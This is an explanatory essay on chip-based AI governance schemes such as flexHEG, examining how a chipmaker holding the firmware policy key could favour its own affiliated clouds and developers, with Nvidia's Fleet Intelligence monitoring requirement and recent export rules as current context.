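# Chip vendors holding policy keys and the risk of self-preferencing against competitors

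## What is a policy key, and what does its holder control?

Companies train and run advanced AI models on specialised chips. A large model needs thousands of these chips and only a few companies can make them, so several researchers have proposed governing AI through chips that report on the work they do or block some of it. The rules would have to change as AI changes, including on chips that customers already own, so a chip would accept new rules only if they came with a valid digital signature. The policy key is the secret cryptographic key that produces this signature. The key holder is whoever can sign with it, even if another organisation wrote the rules.

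Suppose two cloud companies, A and B, own identical chips. The chipmaker signs the rules for both clouds and has invested in Cloud A. It then signs a new rule on large training runs, which both clouds have to install or lose the use of their chips. If the rule happens to suit the way Cloud A arranges its machines, or if Cloud A's engineers saw the text a month early, Cloud A has an advantage over Cloud B, and the chipmaker benefits through its investment.

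The case is hypothetical. No chipmaker is known to have biased a governance update, meaning a signed change to the rules that a chip enforces or reports on, as opposed to an ordinary bug fix. The worry rests on what the technology would permit, what a chipmaker would stand to earn, and how companies in similar positions have behaved. The technology comes first because a chipmaker could not act on the motive without it.

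### Signatures, firmware and attestation

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one secret and makes the other public. To sign a file, software computes a short fingerprint of it, called a hash, and combines the hash with the secret key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file and the signer, and the check fails if even one character of the file has changed. A signature therefore shows who approved a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether its contents are sensible or fair.

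Firmware is the low-level software that runs on the chip itself and starts before any user program. Many chips have a feature called secure boot, which uses a public key stored on the chip to check the firmware's signature at start-up and blocks firmware that fails the check. On present devices the manufacturer signs the firmware, as Petrie and Aarne explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). Secure boot makes firmware a better place to put rules than ordinary software, which an owner can replace. A companion feature, rollback protection, keeps a version number in secure memory and blocks older firmware, so the owner cannot go back to earlier rules. But an attacker with physical access to the chip can sometimes get unsigned firmware past secure boot by disturbing the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the signature check.

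Attestation sends information the other way, from the chip to outsiders. The chip uses its own secret key to sign statements about its identity, software or use. A regulator or customer can check these statements if they know which public keys belong to genuine chips. Petrie and Aarne note that the chipmaker would typically supply the list of those keys. A chipmaker could therefore influence which chips outsiders trust, as well as which rules a chip accepts.

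### The flexHEG design

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest proposal of this kind. It is the first of three parts that the British research agency ARIA commissioned, and *Technical Options* is the second. The proposed design is called flexHEG. David Dalrymple (known as Davidad), one of the four authors, came up with the original concept.

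A flexHEG puts an AI chip and an auxiliary processor, called the guarantee processor, inside one tamper-proof case. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions that pass between them. It could count the operations used to train a model, confirm roughly where the chip is, or confirm that a developer ran certain safety tests. It could then sign a statement of the conclusion without revealing the detail, for instance that training a model took fewer than a stated number of operations. If someone breaks into the case, a separate system wipes the secret keys and can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

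The factory would load the first set of rules into the guarantee processor's firmware, and updates with the right signatures would later replace them. Owners might prefer to skip an update that restricts them, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor should have to install an update every three months, say, or stop the AI chip from operating. The interval is adjustable. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) imagine one month for the earliest versions, while bugs are still turning up. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the design, Davidad wants policies that can change perhaps every ten minutes, fast enough to respond to an AI emergency. A cloud provider on the three-month schedule would need the key holder's cooperation four times a year, or more than 50,000 times if its chips needed contact with the key holder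 every ten minutes.

The design also allows for operating licences, which are signed permits, usually with an expiry date, for a particular device or activity. A developer might need one for a very large training run and get it after passing an audit. The authority can withdraw permission by declining to renew the licence. Petrie and colleagues point out that this is the only reliable way to shut a chip down remotely, since an owner who controls what reaches the chip could block a "stop" signal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a similar scheme in which licences are temporary passwords, each unlocking a set amount of computing work, after which the chip shuts down or slows.

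Most of this has not been built yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that rates the technological readiness of on-chip mechanisms as low and finds no functional prototypes. Petrie and Aarne do mention one flexHEG prototype, which works by measuring power use, but it is far from a product.

### One update, from draft to chip

Go back to Clouds A and B, and suppose a regulator wants developers to hold a licence before any training run above 10^26 operations.

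Somebody has to turn the regulator's sentence into code. The code must recognise a training run, decide which operations count towards the total, and deal with developers who split one big run into several small ones. For the last problem, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the device could hold back data from outside the cluster for about three months unless an auditor has vouched for it. Someone reading the regulator's sentence would hardly notice that choice, but it could matter a great deal to a cloud provider whose customers bring in new data every day. Whoever writes the code makes dozens of such choices, and few people outside the chipmaker would know the hardware well enough to challenge them.

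The key holder then computes the hash of the finished firmware and signs it. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for the check that the chip will later run. Its inputs are the firmware, the signatures, a list of approved signers and the number of signatures required. Requiring joint signing is a possible safeguard, but the number can also be one. The code counts valid signatures from different signers and returns "true" once there are enough, without examining what the rule does.

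Delivering the update is easy because it can travel by any channel. Even a data centre with no internet connection can receive it over a one-way link. Someone still has to choose the release date and decide who is told beforehand.

The guarantee processor in each chip recomputes the hash and checks the signature against public keys installed when the device was assembled. With rollback protection, it also rejects any version numbered lower than the stored one. Cloud A's and Cloud B's chips go through the same steps.

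Operating licences enforce firmware updates by specifying the minimum version a chip must run. A chip stops if its firmware is older than that, or if its secure clock shows that its licence has expired. With three-month licences, Cloud B could ignore the new rule for at most three months. Once it has installed the update, any run that exceeds the limit halts unless Cloud B has a licence for it.

The key holder therefore controls the text of the rules and has a say over when they take effect. It can also do a great deal by not signing. Aarne and Petrie observe that if the signers fail to agree on the next update, every device could lock down when the current one expires. They suggest letting some fraction of the signers extend the old version. They also consider a signer that gets around the restrictions on its own chips and then withholds updates from everyone else. An update can also change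 who may sign the next one.

Ideally, the chip itself would reject unfair rules. Davidad's original vision included a similar feature, a ruleset that limits what later rulesets may contain, but Petrie and colleagues think it is most likely infeasible in early versions. As an example of the difficulty, Aarne and Petrie say that nobody knows how to state precisely, in terms a chip could check, that future rules must not favour or harm particular states. A ban on favouring particular companies would have the same problem.

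### Chips that verify and chips that enforce

All of that assumes the chip enforces rules, but a flexHEG can also be set up only to verify. The chip then never blocks any work, and the owner can choose whether to ask it for a signed statement about what it has been doing. Updates can be voluntary, because the statement identifies the ruleset it refers to. Any pressure to comply comes from outside, such as from a government that threatens sanctions. As a middle course, an owner can voluntarily lock its own chips to a ruleset for a fixed period.

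Enforcement gives whoever sets the rules much more power than verification alone. Petrie and colleagues write that with enforcement, the rule-setter can "very cheaply exert great power" over how people use the devices. They argue that verification alone gives states no coercive power they did not already have. That seems right about states, which can inspect and fine people anyway, but it is less reassuring about a chipmaker, which has no such powers. If export permits or big customers came to depend on a chip's signed statement, the chipmaker would gain new influence over who can obtain a clean one. Cloud B might then lose a contract even though its chips kept running.

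### Four roles, and who would fill them

It helps to pull apart four jobs that a single company might do at once:

- making the chip, which includes installing the public keys it will trust
- writing the rule
- signing the update
- granting licences or exemptions

A company that only signs rules written by a regulator has little room for favouritism beyond the timing of its signature, but one that also drafts the rules has much more. Licences and exemptions give the most direct control, because a licence can single out one customer's machines, whereas a general rule binds every user. A general rule can still affect users unequally. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a ruleset that slows down one type of chip or model that a particular state happens to rely on.

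Most proposals give the last two jobs to governments. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a national regulator or treaty body sets the quotas and issues the licences. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the idea, proposes setting the rules through a multilateral process and suggests that updates carry several signatures. Davidad would let one country or a handful start, and the quorum of signers could then vote to change its own membership. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal to scatter thousands of small licence checks across a chip, mentions approval by several independent parties as a possible extension.

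Petrie and colleagues are the least specific about who could set and update the rules, allowing for anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. The basic version in the third part requires a signature from every member of a small group of major states or blocs. Aarne and Petrie write that under an alternative with weighted votes, major multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. They don't name any companies, but the chipmaker seems to have as much leverage as any.

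Other passages allow for company control from the start. Petrie and Aarne describe modified firmware that would need occasional authorisation "from the manufacturer or a regulator". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* considers licensing under national regulation or corporate policies.

James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that a firmware update could add licensing to existing chips within a year, if they have firmware verification, rollback protection and secure memory that survives a power cut. If the mechanism is instead built into the hardware of new chips, Petrie and Aarne estimate that those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from the day the chipmaker starts work, to displace the others in frontier AI development. The firmware route depends on secure boot, which on today's chips verifies firmware with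 the manufacturer's key. Even if a regulator issued the licences, the company that made the component would still have to sign the update that makes a chip require one. The chipmaker could therefore easily end up as the key holder in early schemes without anyone having decided that it should be.

### Self-preferencing

The three-part flexHEG report takes abuse seriously but focuses on abuse by governments. In the first part, the main protection is that several major states must approve every rule, so that no single state can use the rules for its own political goals. The threat models in the second part cover AI developers who cheat on domestic rules, states that cheat on treaties, and outsiders who want to steal models. Petrie and Aarne list the theft of authorisation keys among the possible attacks, but not the use of a key for profit by its rightful holder. The third part cites commercial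 pressure as a reason for weak security, since chip companies rush products out to stay ahead of competitors. None of the three parts discusses a chipmaker that signs the rules while owning a stake in some of the companies that must obey them. Some of the safeguards would still help, particularly open-source designs and multiple signatures.

Other papers discuss the chipmaker's commercial interest mainly as a reason to participate. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explicitly raises the question of who sets the rules for governed hardware, and treats getting chipmakers to participate as the hard part. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests that licensing might let chipmakers sell to customers that export restrictions now prevent them from supplying.

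Self-preferencing means favouring one's own products or partners over competitors' by using control of something those competitors need. Here, competitors need a valid signature or licence. The partners are the chipmaker's affiliates, meaning any cloud, AI developer or product that it owns, has invested in or shares revenue with.

A government that misuses the same keys has different aims, such as crippling a rival state's AI programme or silencing people it dislikes, and it usually has to stop somebody's chips to achieve them. A two-week head start, or a few per cent of lost speed for a competitor, can be enough to give a commercial advantage, and either can pass for ordinary engineering. The remedies also differ, because states with opposed interests have every reason to read one another's rules closely but much less reason to notice a threshold that favours one cloud over another, especially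 if they relied on the chipmaker to draft it.

A stricter rule for Cloud B may be justified if, for example, Cloud B keeps its chips where thieves could easily reach them. A fairer test of self-preferencing than unequal treatment alone is whether the chipmaker would have signed the same rule on the same day if it had invested in Cloud B instead. Cases are harder to classify when both the chipmaker and a government are involved. If a government orders an exemption for Cloud A because it wants a national champion, the chipmaker profits but the preference is the government's. If the chipmaker drafted the exemption and the government merely approved it, the exemption is better described as self-preferencing.

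## How could a signed update favour the chipmaker's own side?

Petrie and colleagues expect a ruleset to be generally the same for everyone, so whoever sets it could not easily turn it against one company. That offers some protection, but much of what matters to a cloud provider is outside the ruleset, such as who hears about a rule first and who waits longest for a licence.

A chipmaker could favour its affiliates in at least seven ways. It could exempt named customers from the rules, choose thresholds that mostly catch rivals, or design checks that slow rivals' machines more. It could also warn affiliates early, delay other companies' licences, punish other companies' breaches more harshly, or make commercial use of the data the chips report. All seven are hypothetical, and each would sometimes have an innocent explanation.

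### Exempting customers by name

The crudest method is to exempt a list of chips from a rule. Suppose a licence is required for training runs above 10^26 operations, but the code skips that check on 80,000 serial numbers that all belong to Cloud A. Cloud A's customers would then avoid the audit fees and permit delays that Cloud B's customers face. The chipmaker's sales records would mostly show which chips to list, and somebody would have to sign the file. The chipmaker could explain the exemption by saying that Cloud A had volunteered for a pilot, or that an earlier version of the check had crashed Cloud A's machines.

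The list could favour Cloud A without naming it, by exempting a product number that only Cloud A has bought. It could also cover AI models. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities might sign particular workloads as safe, such as running a specific model with specific safeguards, which chips could then run without a licence. They imagine that most chips serving finished models might operate this way, with owners applying for licences only when they want to develop something new. A listing would be valuable to an AI developer because customers could run its model without applying for a licence. A chipmaker with its own models could list those first and explain, perhaps truthfully, that its engineers had tested them most thoroughly. Petrie and colleagues warn that people would have to decide "very deliberately" who may grant such approvals, though they have states in mind. The approvals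 are also meant to be irrevocable, so a favour would be hard to undo.

### Thresholds that fall mainly on rivals

A signed update could favour one customer over another without naming either, by setting a size threshold. One proposal in the flexHEG report is to let chips run without detailed checks if their cluster is small enough, and its connection to the outside narrow enough, that it could not be part of something bigger. Somebody has to choose the size limit. If Cloud A rents out blocks of 1,000 chips and Cloud B rents out blocks of 1,500, a limit of 1,200 exempts the first and catches the second. A limit of 800 would catch both, and a limit of 2,000 neither. The chipmaker could defend any of the three on safety grounds, since nobody knows exactly where the danger starts. To get the limit that suits it, the chipmaker would need only a say in the drafting and a fair idea of how its customers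 arrange their machines. It probably knows the arrangements already from selling and supporting the equipment.

A signed update could also favour the chipmaker's networking equipment. Chips in a cluster constantly exchange data through network cards, and some clouds would rather not buy those from the chipmaker. Petrie and colleagues mention that Amazon was working on its own cards, which would encrypt all traffic between servers. Suppose a governance update counts traffic as verified only if it passes through a card the chipmaker has certified. A cloud with its own cards would then have to replace them or ask a competitor to certify them. The chipmaker would say that it can vouch only for the security of its own card, and it may well be right. It would also have a good engineering reason to put the checks in the network card, since Petrie and Aarne consider a modified one a promising place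 for the guarantee processor. They list compatibility with existing interconnects as a design goal, which such a rule would undermine, but a chipmaker could nominally meet that goal by eventually certifying other makers' cards.

A signed update could also favour the chipmaker's side by setting different rules for different locations. An essay from IFP, an American think tank, proposes hardware that would allow usage policies to vary by location. If a chipmaker's affiliates had no data centres in some region, the chipmaker would lose little by drafting strict rules for it.

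### Early notice, with a worked example

Early notice of an update can give the chipmaker's affiliates an advantage even when the rule itself is fair. An email from someone who has seen the draft and knows the likely date is enough, and whoever writes, tests or signs the update knows both. The company also has a good reason to share this information. Before releasing an update that can stop chips, a sensible company would test it on real machines, and its affiliates are the natural volunteers.

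To see what a warning could be worth, suppose the chipmaker publishes a rule that every cluster must pass a new certification within 90 days, after which uncertified chips stop. The work involves an audit, some software changes and retesting customers' jobs, and takes either cloud 111 days. Cloud A heard about the rule 60 days before publication and started at once, so it finishes on day 51, with 39 days to spare. Cloud B starts on the day of publication and finishes on day 111. Its 50,000 chips stop on day 90 and sit idle for three weeks:

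50,000 chips × 21 days × 24 hours = 25.2 million chip-hours

Cloud B's idle time can be valued at the rental price of the H100, an Nvidia chip that many clouds rent out. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the mid-October price at $2.74 an hour in an index of neocloud transactions and at a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised offers. The idle time therefore costs Cloud B about $69 million at the transaction price, or $89 million at the advertised one. The lower figure is the better estimate because it reflects what customers pay.

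Newer chips would raise the cost. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that blends prices from large clouds, neoclouds and marketplaces. It lists Nvidia's H100 at $2.82 an hour and the newer B200 at $3.68, about 30 per cent more.

But the $69 million is lost rent, not lost profit, and it assumes that customers would have rented every chip for every hour. If they had rented 80 per cent of those hours, the loss would be $55 million. That adjustment matters now because The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. The estimate also leaves out customers who move to Cloud A and don't come back, refunds for broken service promises, and the cost to an AI developer of finishing a model three weeks late.

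Cloud B suffers alone because the chipmaker combined a short deadline with a private warning to Cloud A. If the chipmaker had allowed 111 days, neither cloud would have lost anything, and the warning would have given Cloud A little advantage. If the deadline had been 90 days and neither cloud had heard early, both would have been idle for three weeks. Even 21 days' warning would have been enough to keep Cloud A running. The chipmaker could defend the deadline as urgent and the warning as testing, and an investigator who considered them separately might accept both explanations.

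Vague dates make this kind of knowledge more valuable. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help combat chip smuggling. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Nothing suggests that Nvidia has told anyone the date privately, and installing a monitoring tool should take far less work than the invented certification. But if a requirement took more work, a cloud that knew the date would have a real advantage over one that had to guess.

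### Checks that cost rivals more speed

Checking a rule takes time, memory or network capacity, and the amount would differ between clusters. Petrie and colleagues sketch a scheme for measuring the computation behind a model, in which each guarantee processor passes a signed receipt along with its results and later processors add the receipts up. The burden could depend on how often the chips exchange results, which varies with the network and with how a developer splits up the job. If the chipmaker's engineers test the check on Cloud A's machines and tune it until the slowdown there is negligible, it will probably run better on Cloud A than anywhere else. This could happen without any intent to harm competitors, but engineers who did intend harm could do much the same thing and say they had optimised for the equipment they had.

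As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne say an overhead of 1 to 2 per cent would not be a significant burden in typical scenarios, rising to 5 per cent if regulations require the checks and 20 per cent with high-level support. Those limits leave plenty of room for unequal treatment. Suppose a check required by regulation slows Cloud A by 1 per cent and Cloud B by 5 per cent, both within the limit. Over a year, Cloud B's 50,000 chips lose 21.9 million chip-hours, worth $60 million at the transaction price, of which $48 million comes from the four-point gap between the clouds. The total is nearly as much as the loss from the three-week shutdown. Unlike a shutdown, which makes the news, a 5 per cent slowdown might escape a customer's notice.

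This route requires control of the code, which must be signed, though perhaps not by a regulator. Petrie and Aarne allow for different types of update to need approval from different stakeholders. That makes sense for urgent security repairs, which shouldn't have to wait for a committee. But a change that speeds up a check on one kind of network looks like an ordinary bug fix. If the chipmaker can sign bug fixes alone, it could change how heavily a rule burdens one kind of network relative to others without changing the rule itself.

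### Slow licences and selective enforcement

The chipmaker could also favour Cloud A without an update, by delaying Cloud B. Suppose both clouds need a licence for large training runs, and Cloud A's applications take one week while Cloud B's take six. The chipmaker could cause the difference if it issued the licences or merely handled one step, such as the technical review. It might say that Cloud B had filled in the forms badly. This could easily be true, since Cloud A's engineers may know the reviewers and what they look for.

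Renewals are more dangerous than first applications because the chips are already earning money. If a licence covers all use of the chips, a three-week delay in renewing it would lose Cloud B the same 25.2 million chip-hours as in the certification example. Petrie and colleagues suggest limiting the harm with a baseline ruleset, which defines the work a chip can still do after its licence runs out. They compare it to a bill of rights. It would let Cloud B keep serving its smaller customers, but not one that wants to train a very large model, which may be the customer Cloud A would most like to take.

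Selective enforcement comes after a breach. Say both clouds moved some chips to a building they hadn't registered. Cloud A gets a warning, and Cloud B loses its licences for a month. To enforce selectively, the chipmaker needs to know about the breaches and have some influence over the response. No two breaches are quite alike, so it can always point to a difference, such as Cloud B having moved more chips or taken longer to admit it.

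Enforcement can also happen quietly, through location checks. A chip can confirm roughly where it is by messaging a landmark, a trusted computer at a known place, and timing the reply. A location rule could put the chip into a restricted mode if it cannot confirm that it is somewhere permitted. Petrie and colleagues point out that whoever runs the landmarks could then shut down a particular device by ignoring its messages. Anonymous messages would make that harder, though Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the operator might refuse to answer them. Letting chips use landmarks run by several states seems the stronger protection, as long as the chipmaker doesn't run them all.

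Location readings also leave a lot to judgement. Voltgrid News cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A chip that seems to be 15 miles from its registered address might have been smuggled, or the measurement might be off. Whoever decides which explanation to accept can be lenient with one cloud provider and strict with another.

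Chipmakers can make such decisions without a policy key. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reports that Nvidia will send inspectors for on-site checks, which means someone must choose whom to inspect. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status. Both measures rely on commercial pressure rather than commands to a chip. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). None of these reports shows Nvidia favouring an affiliate, but they do show that a chipmaker can set conditions and check compliance before anyone builds a flexHEG.

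### Commercial use of what the chips report

The receipts that prove compliance could also be useful to a competitor. In the schemes that Petrie and colleagues describe, the receipts might record how much computation and data went into a model, its type of architecture, or whether its developer used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. They could also reveal when chips were idle, because a developer that wants to prove it has *not* trained a very large model may have to account for everything its chips did.

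If Cloud A's sales team knew that a third of Cloud B's chips stood idle last month, it could better estimate how far Cloud B might cut its prices to win a contract. An AI developer that the chipmaker has invested in would want to know that a rival had just started a training run five times the size of its last one. The chipmaker needs only access to the reports and someone willing to pass them on. It could say, perhaps truthfully, that it collects the data to find faults and plan future products.

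A flexHEG should reduce this risk, because it can release only its conclusions. But some claims, including some that a model is safe, are too vague for a chip to check. For these, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a representative of the checking party could read the detailed receipts in a controlled room and take away only what they can remember. A representative who worked for the chipmaker might still remember much of what they read.

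Current monitoring reveals less than a training receipt would. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server telemetry (routine readings from the machines) and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers of the affected clouds also have an interest in the data, and Seyfferth's *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (2026) advises them on what to clarify.

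### Signing power and discretion

Only some of the seven routes depend on a signed update, and publishing the firmware would expose only some of them.

| Route | What the chipmaker must control or know | Needs a signed update? | Would published firmware reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named exemptions | Text of the rule; customer records | Yes | Yes, if the list is public too |
| Skewed thresholds | Text of the rule; customers' cluster designs | Yes | The number, but not whom it hurts |
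| Early notice | The draft and the likely date | No | No |
| Slow licences | Licensing, or one step of it | No | No |
| Costlier checks | Code for the check; customers' set-ups | Yes | Partly, with speed tests |
| Commercial use of data | Reports from rivals' chips | No | What the chips send, but not who uses it |
| Selective enforcement | Licences, landmarks or inspections | No | No |

Even the three routes that need a signed update don't need the chipmaker's own signature. If a regulator held the policy key and the chipmaker drafted the rules, the regulator could sign a skewed threshold without realising its effect, though it would be much more likely to notice a list of exempt serial numbers. Taking the key away from the chipmaker would therefore make named exemptions very risky, make thresholds and checks somewhat harder to skew, and do almost nothing about the other four routes. Licences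 are signed too, but not necessarily with the policy key.

The policy key also lets the chipmaker act without anyone else reviewing the update, and gives it some control over timing. In the certification example, the chipmaker could set a deadline that suited Cloud A because it also controlled the publication date. A company that only leaked a regulator's draft would have to accept the regulator's deadline. If the regulator allowed 120 days, the leak would save Cloud A no idle time.

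The company that designs the main chip may not be the only key holder to worry about. Petrie and Aarne note that each accelerator has components from several manufacturers, so a firmware scheme would not necessarily need the main designer's help. A network card maker that signed the rules and also owned a cloud would be just as tempted to favour that cloud.

### What open-source firmware would reveal

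The flexHEG report calls for the design to be fully open source. The IFP essay also argues for openness, so that independent experts can confirm that there are no hidden weaknesses or backdoors. Openness would work well against named exemptions, because anyone could read the list or at least see that there was one. If the chipmaker hashed the serial numbers on the list, Cloud B could still hash its own numbers and find that they were missing. If the code instead fetched the exemptions from a separate signed file, that file would have to be public as well. Somebody would also need to confirm that the chips actually ran the published code.

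Early notice can't be detected from the code, which is identical whether Cloud A heard about the update 60 days early or on the day. For slow licences, readers of the code can see that the chip needs a licence, but not that one applicant waited six weeks for it. Petrie and colleagues would like authorities to be able to prove which licences they have and haven't issued, and observe that the second is harder to prove, but neither proof would explain why an application was delayed. With selective enforcement, readers can see what a chip does when its licence runs out or a landmark fails to reply, but not which cloud that will happen to, because a person decides that.

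### Rival chipmakers

A chipmaker's signed update can impose rules only on its own chips, because another maker's chips check signatures against different public keys and would reject it. Intel's compiler, which turns programmers' code into processor instructions, could treat rival processors differently because the programs it produced also ran on them. A governance update, by contrast, can hurt a rival chipmaker only through customers who use both companies' chips.

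A signed update could favour the chipmaker by restricting where models can run. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a model trained with more than a set amount of computation might never be allowed to move to a device that isn't a flexHEG. The rule is meant to stop people from stealing the model or removing its safeguards. But a developer might want to train on one company's chips and then serve customers from a rival's cheaper ones. If the rival had no flexHEG, the developer would have to keep buying from the first company for both jobs. If the rival did have one, someone would still have to decide whether to trust its devices, and the first chipmaker could leave them off its approved list or take a year to add them.

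Strict rules could also backfire by driving customers to the rival, unless the law imposed the same rules on every maker's chips. Cloud B might buy its next 50,000 chips from the rival, but only if the rival had enough to sell and Cloud B's customers could move their software across. In the meantime, Cloud B would still have its old chips to run.

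## What authority do chipmakers have today, and which clouds and AI developers do they back?

No flexHEG is on sale, so no chipmaker yet signs the kind of governance updates that flexHEG's designers describe. Nvidia comes closest. It signs the firmware on its data-centre chips and runs a service that checks whether the chips are genuine. On 30 November 2026, it said it would make its monitoring tool compulsory for some customers. It has also spent heavily on shares in companies that buy or rent its chips and compete with customers in which it has no stake.

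### What Nvidia signs and vouches for

Nvidia already decides what firmware its chips will start, because each chip checks its firmware against Nvidia's key. Its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, also lets it confirm to others what a chip is running. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026), a small program on the customer's server collects readings from the chips and streams them to a service that Nvidia hosts. On newer chips the tool also uses attestation, in which the chip signs a measurement of its firmware and Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service checks the signature using certificates that lead back to Nvidia. The measurement must then match the reference values for an approved version.

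Nvidia decides which firmware versions are approved. That makes sense when the check is only for tampering, because Nvidia knows what its own firmware should look like. But if the firmware one day contained governance rules, Nvidia could decide which chips counted as compliant by choosing which versions to approve. Cloud B might then fail the check even though it was running a safe older version.

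Nvidia's current tool cannot stop a chip. Its program on the server only takes readings and cannot change the customer's settings. Nvidia has published the program's code, so customers can see what data leaves their machines but not what Nvidia does with it. The readings include how busy each chip is and how much power it draws, which helps a customer find idle equipment but could also help a competitor's sales team. Nvidia runs its own cloud, DGX Cloud, but nothing suggests it has used the readings to win business.

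Attestation establishes a chip's identity, but Fleet Intelligence so far supports it only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Hopper chips, the older generation that includes the H100, can also sign statements about their firmware, but the tool collects only readings from them. Location relies on different evidence and is only an estimate. Voltgrid News, relaying a report by Tech Times, adds that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted. A location check also cannot show who is using a chip, which matters if a Chinese company is renting it over the internet.

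### From an optional tool to a requirement

Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence tool in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. It was optional at first. In the anti-smuggling announcement of 30 November, Nvidia said that non-US neoclouds, companies outside the United States whose main business is renting out AI chips, would have to use it. They would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.

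Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. In his written opening remarks, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply. That fairly describes export limits, but Nvidia itself chose to impose the Fleet Intelligence requirement, and decided which tool to use and which customers had to use it, while Congress was still debating a law on the subject.

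Nvidia can enforce the requirement by refusing to sell, and Voltgrid News describes the tool, Fleet Intelligence, as now a condition of buying. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has not said which chip generations the requirement covers or what happens to a cloud that declines. The coverage matters because Fleet Intelligence does not yet support attestation on Hopper chips. If Nvidia insisted on attestation through the tool, a neocloud running on Hopper chips would have to wait for Nvidia to add support or replace its chips, most likely with newer Nvidia ones.

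Customers seem unlikely to resist much. Martin spoke to Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American supplier of Nvidia systems with a hub in Malaysia. He said the company would certainly adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for chips.

### Whether the requirement covers Nvidia's own partners

Nvidia's announcement applies the requirement to "non-US Neocloud providers" and makes no exception for those Nvidia holds shares in. The wording appears to cover Nebius, an Amsterdam company, even though Nvidia took part in its $700 million share sale in December 2024. It also appears to cover Firmus, which is building data centres in Australia and joined a scheme to share its revenue with Nvidia.

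CoreWeave, a neocloud in which Nvidia has invested more, is American and falls outside the requirement. Export controls explain this better than favouritism, which a foreign competitor might suspect. The controls apply to chips that leave the United States, and smugglers need chips in places from which they can move them to China.

The risk of smuggling doesn't fully explain the requirement, which as worded depends on the provider's nationality and not on where the chips are. CoreWeave, an American company, also has data centres in Europe, and its chips there might escape monitoring while a European neocloud's chips nearby do not. Nvidia could reply that American authorities can more easily inspect and punish an American company. Nvidia hasn't said how it will treat such cases, so they would be a sensible place to look for bias once the requirement takes effect.

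Two of Nvidia's partners, Lambda and IREN, used the tool early and gave feedback during development, according to Converge Digest. Nvidia has invested in Lambda, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with IREN, an Australian company, to build five gigawatts of data centres. Early testing like this could give an affiliate a head start, but any advantage was probably small, because Lambda is American and so does not need the tool, and everyone else has been able to install it since May.

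### Control over supply

Nvidia's power to set conditions depends on how badly customers want its chips. At one time it could choose which clouds would grow. The Information reported in *Why Nvidia Aids Cloud Rivals of AWS, Google and Microsoft* that Nvidia had given two young cloud companies its latest chips while Microsoft, Google and Amazon had limited access. The three large companies were designing their own AI chips, which the two young ones had no plans to do.

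This is the closest thing here to an example of Nvidia favouring some customers for its own commercial benefit. It involved no governance rule, and a company may ordinarily choose its customers. But Nvidia's motive was to strengthen clouds that would keep buying from it, and a chipmaker might use a governance update to favour such clouds for the same reason, even if it owned no shares in them. The recent oversupply of chips and falling rental prices weaken this kind of leverage, at least for now.

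### The remote access rule

Export controls would achieve little if a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, refers to reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS had already issued a rule in November 2026 to close this gap. Martin reports that companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

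The government chose those countries and grants the licences, so Nvidia has less discretion here than over Fleet Intelligence. Rudometkin complained that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now face a new layer of compliance. That burden falls on both Nvidia's partners and non-partners.

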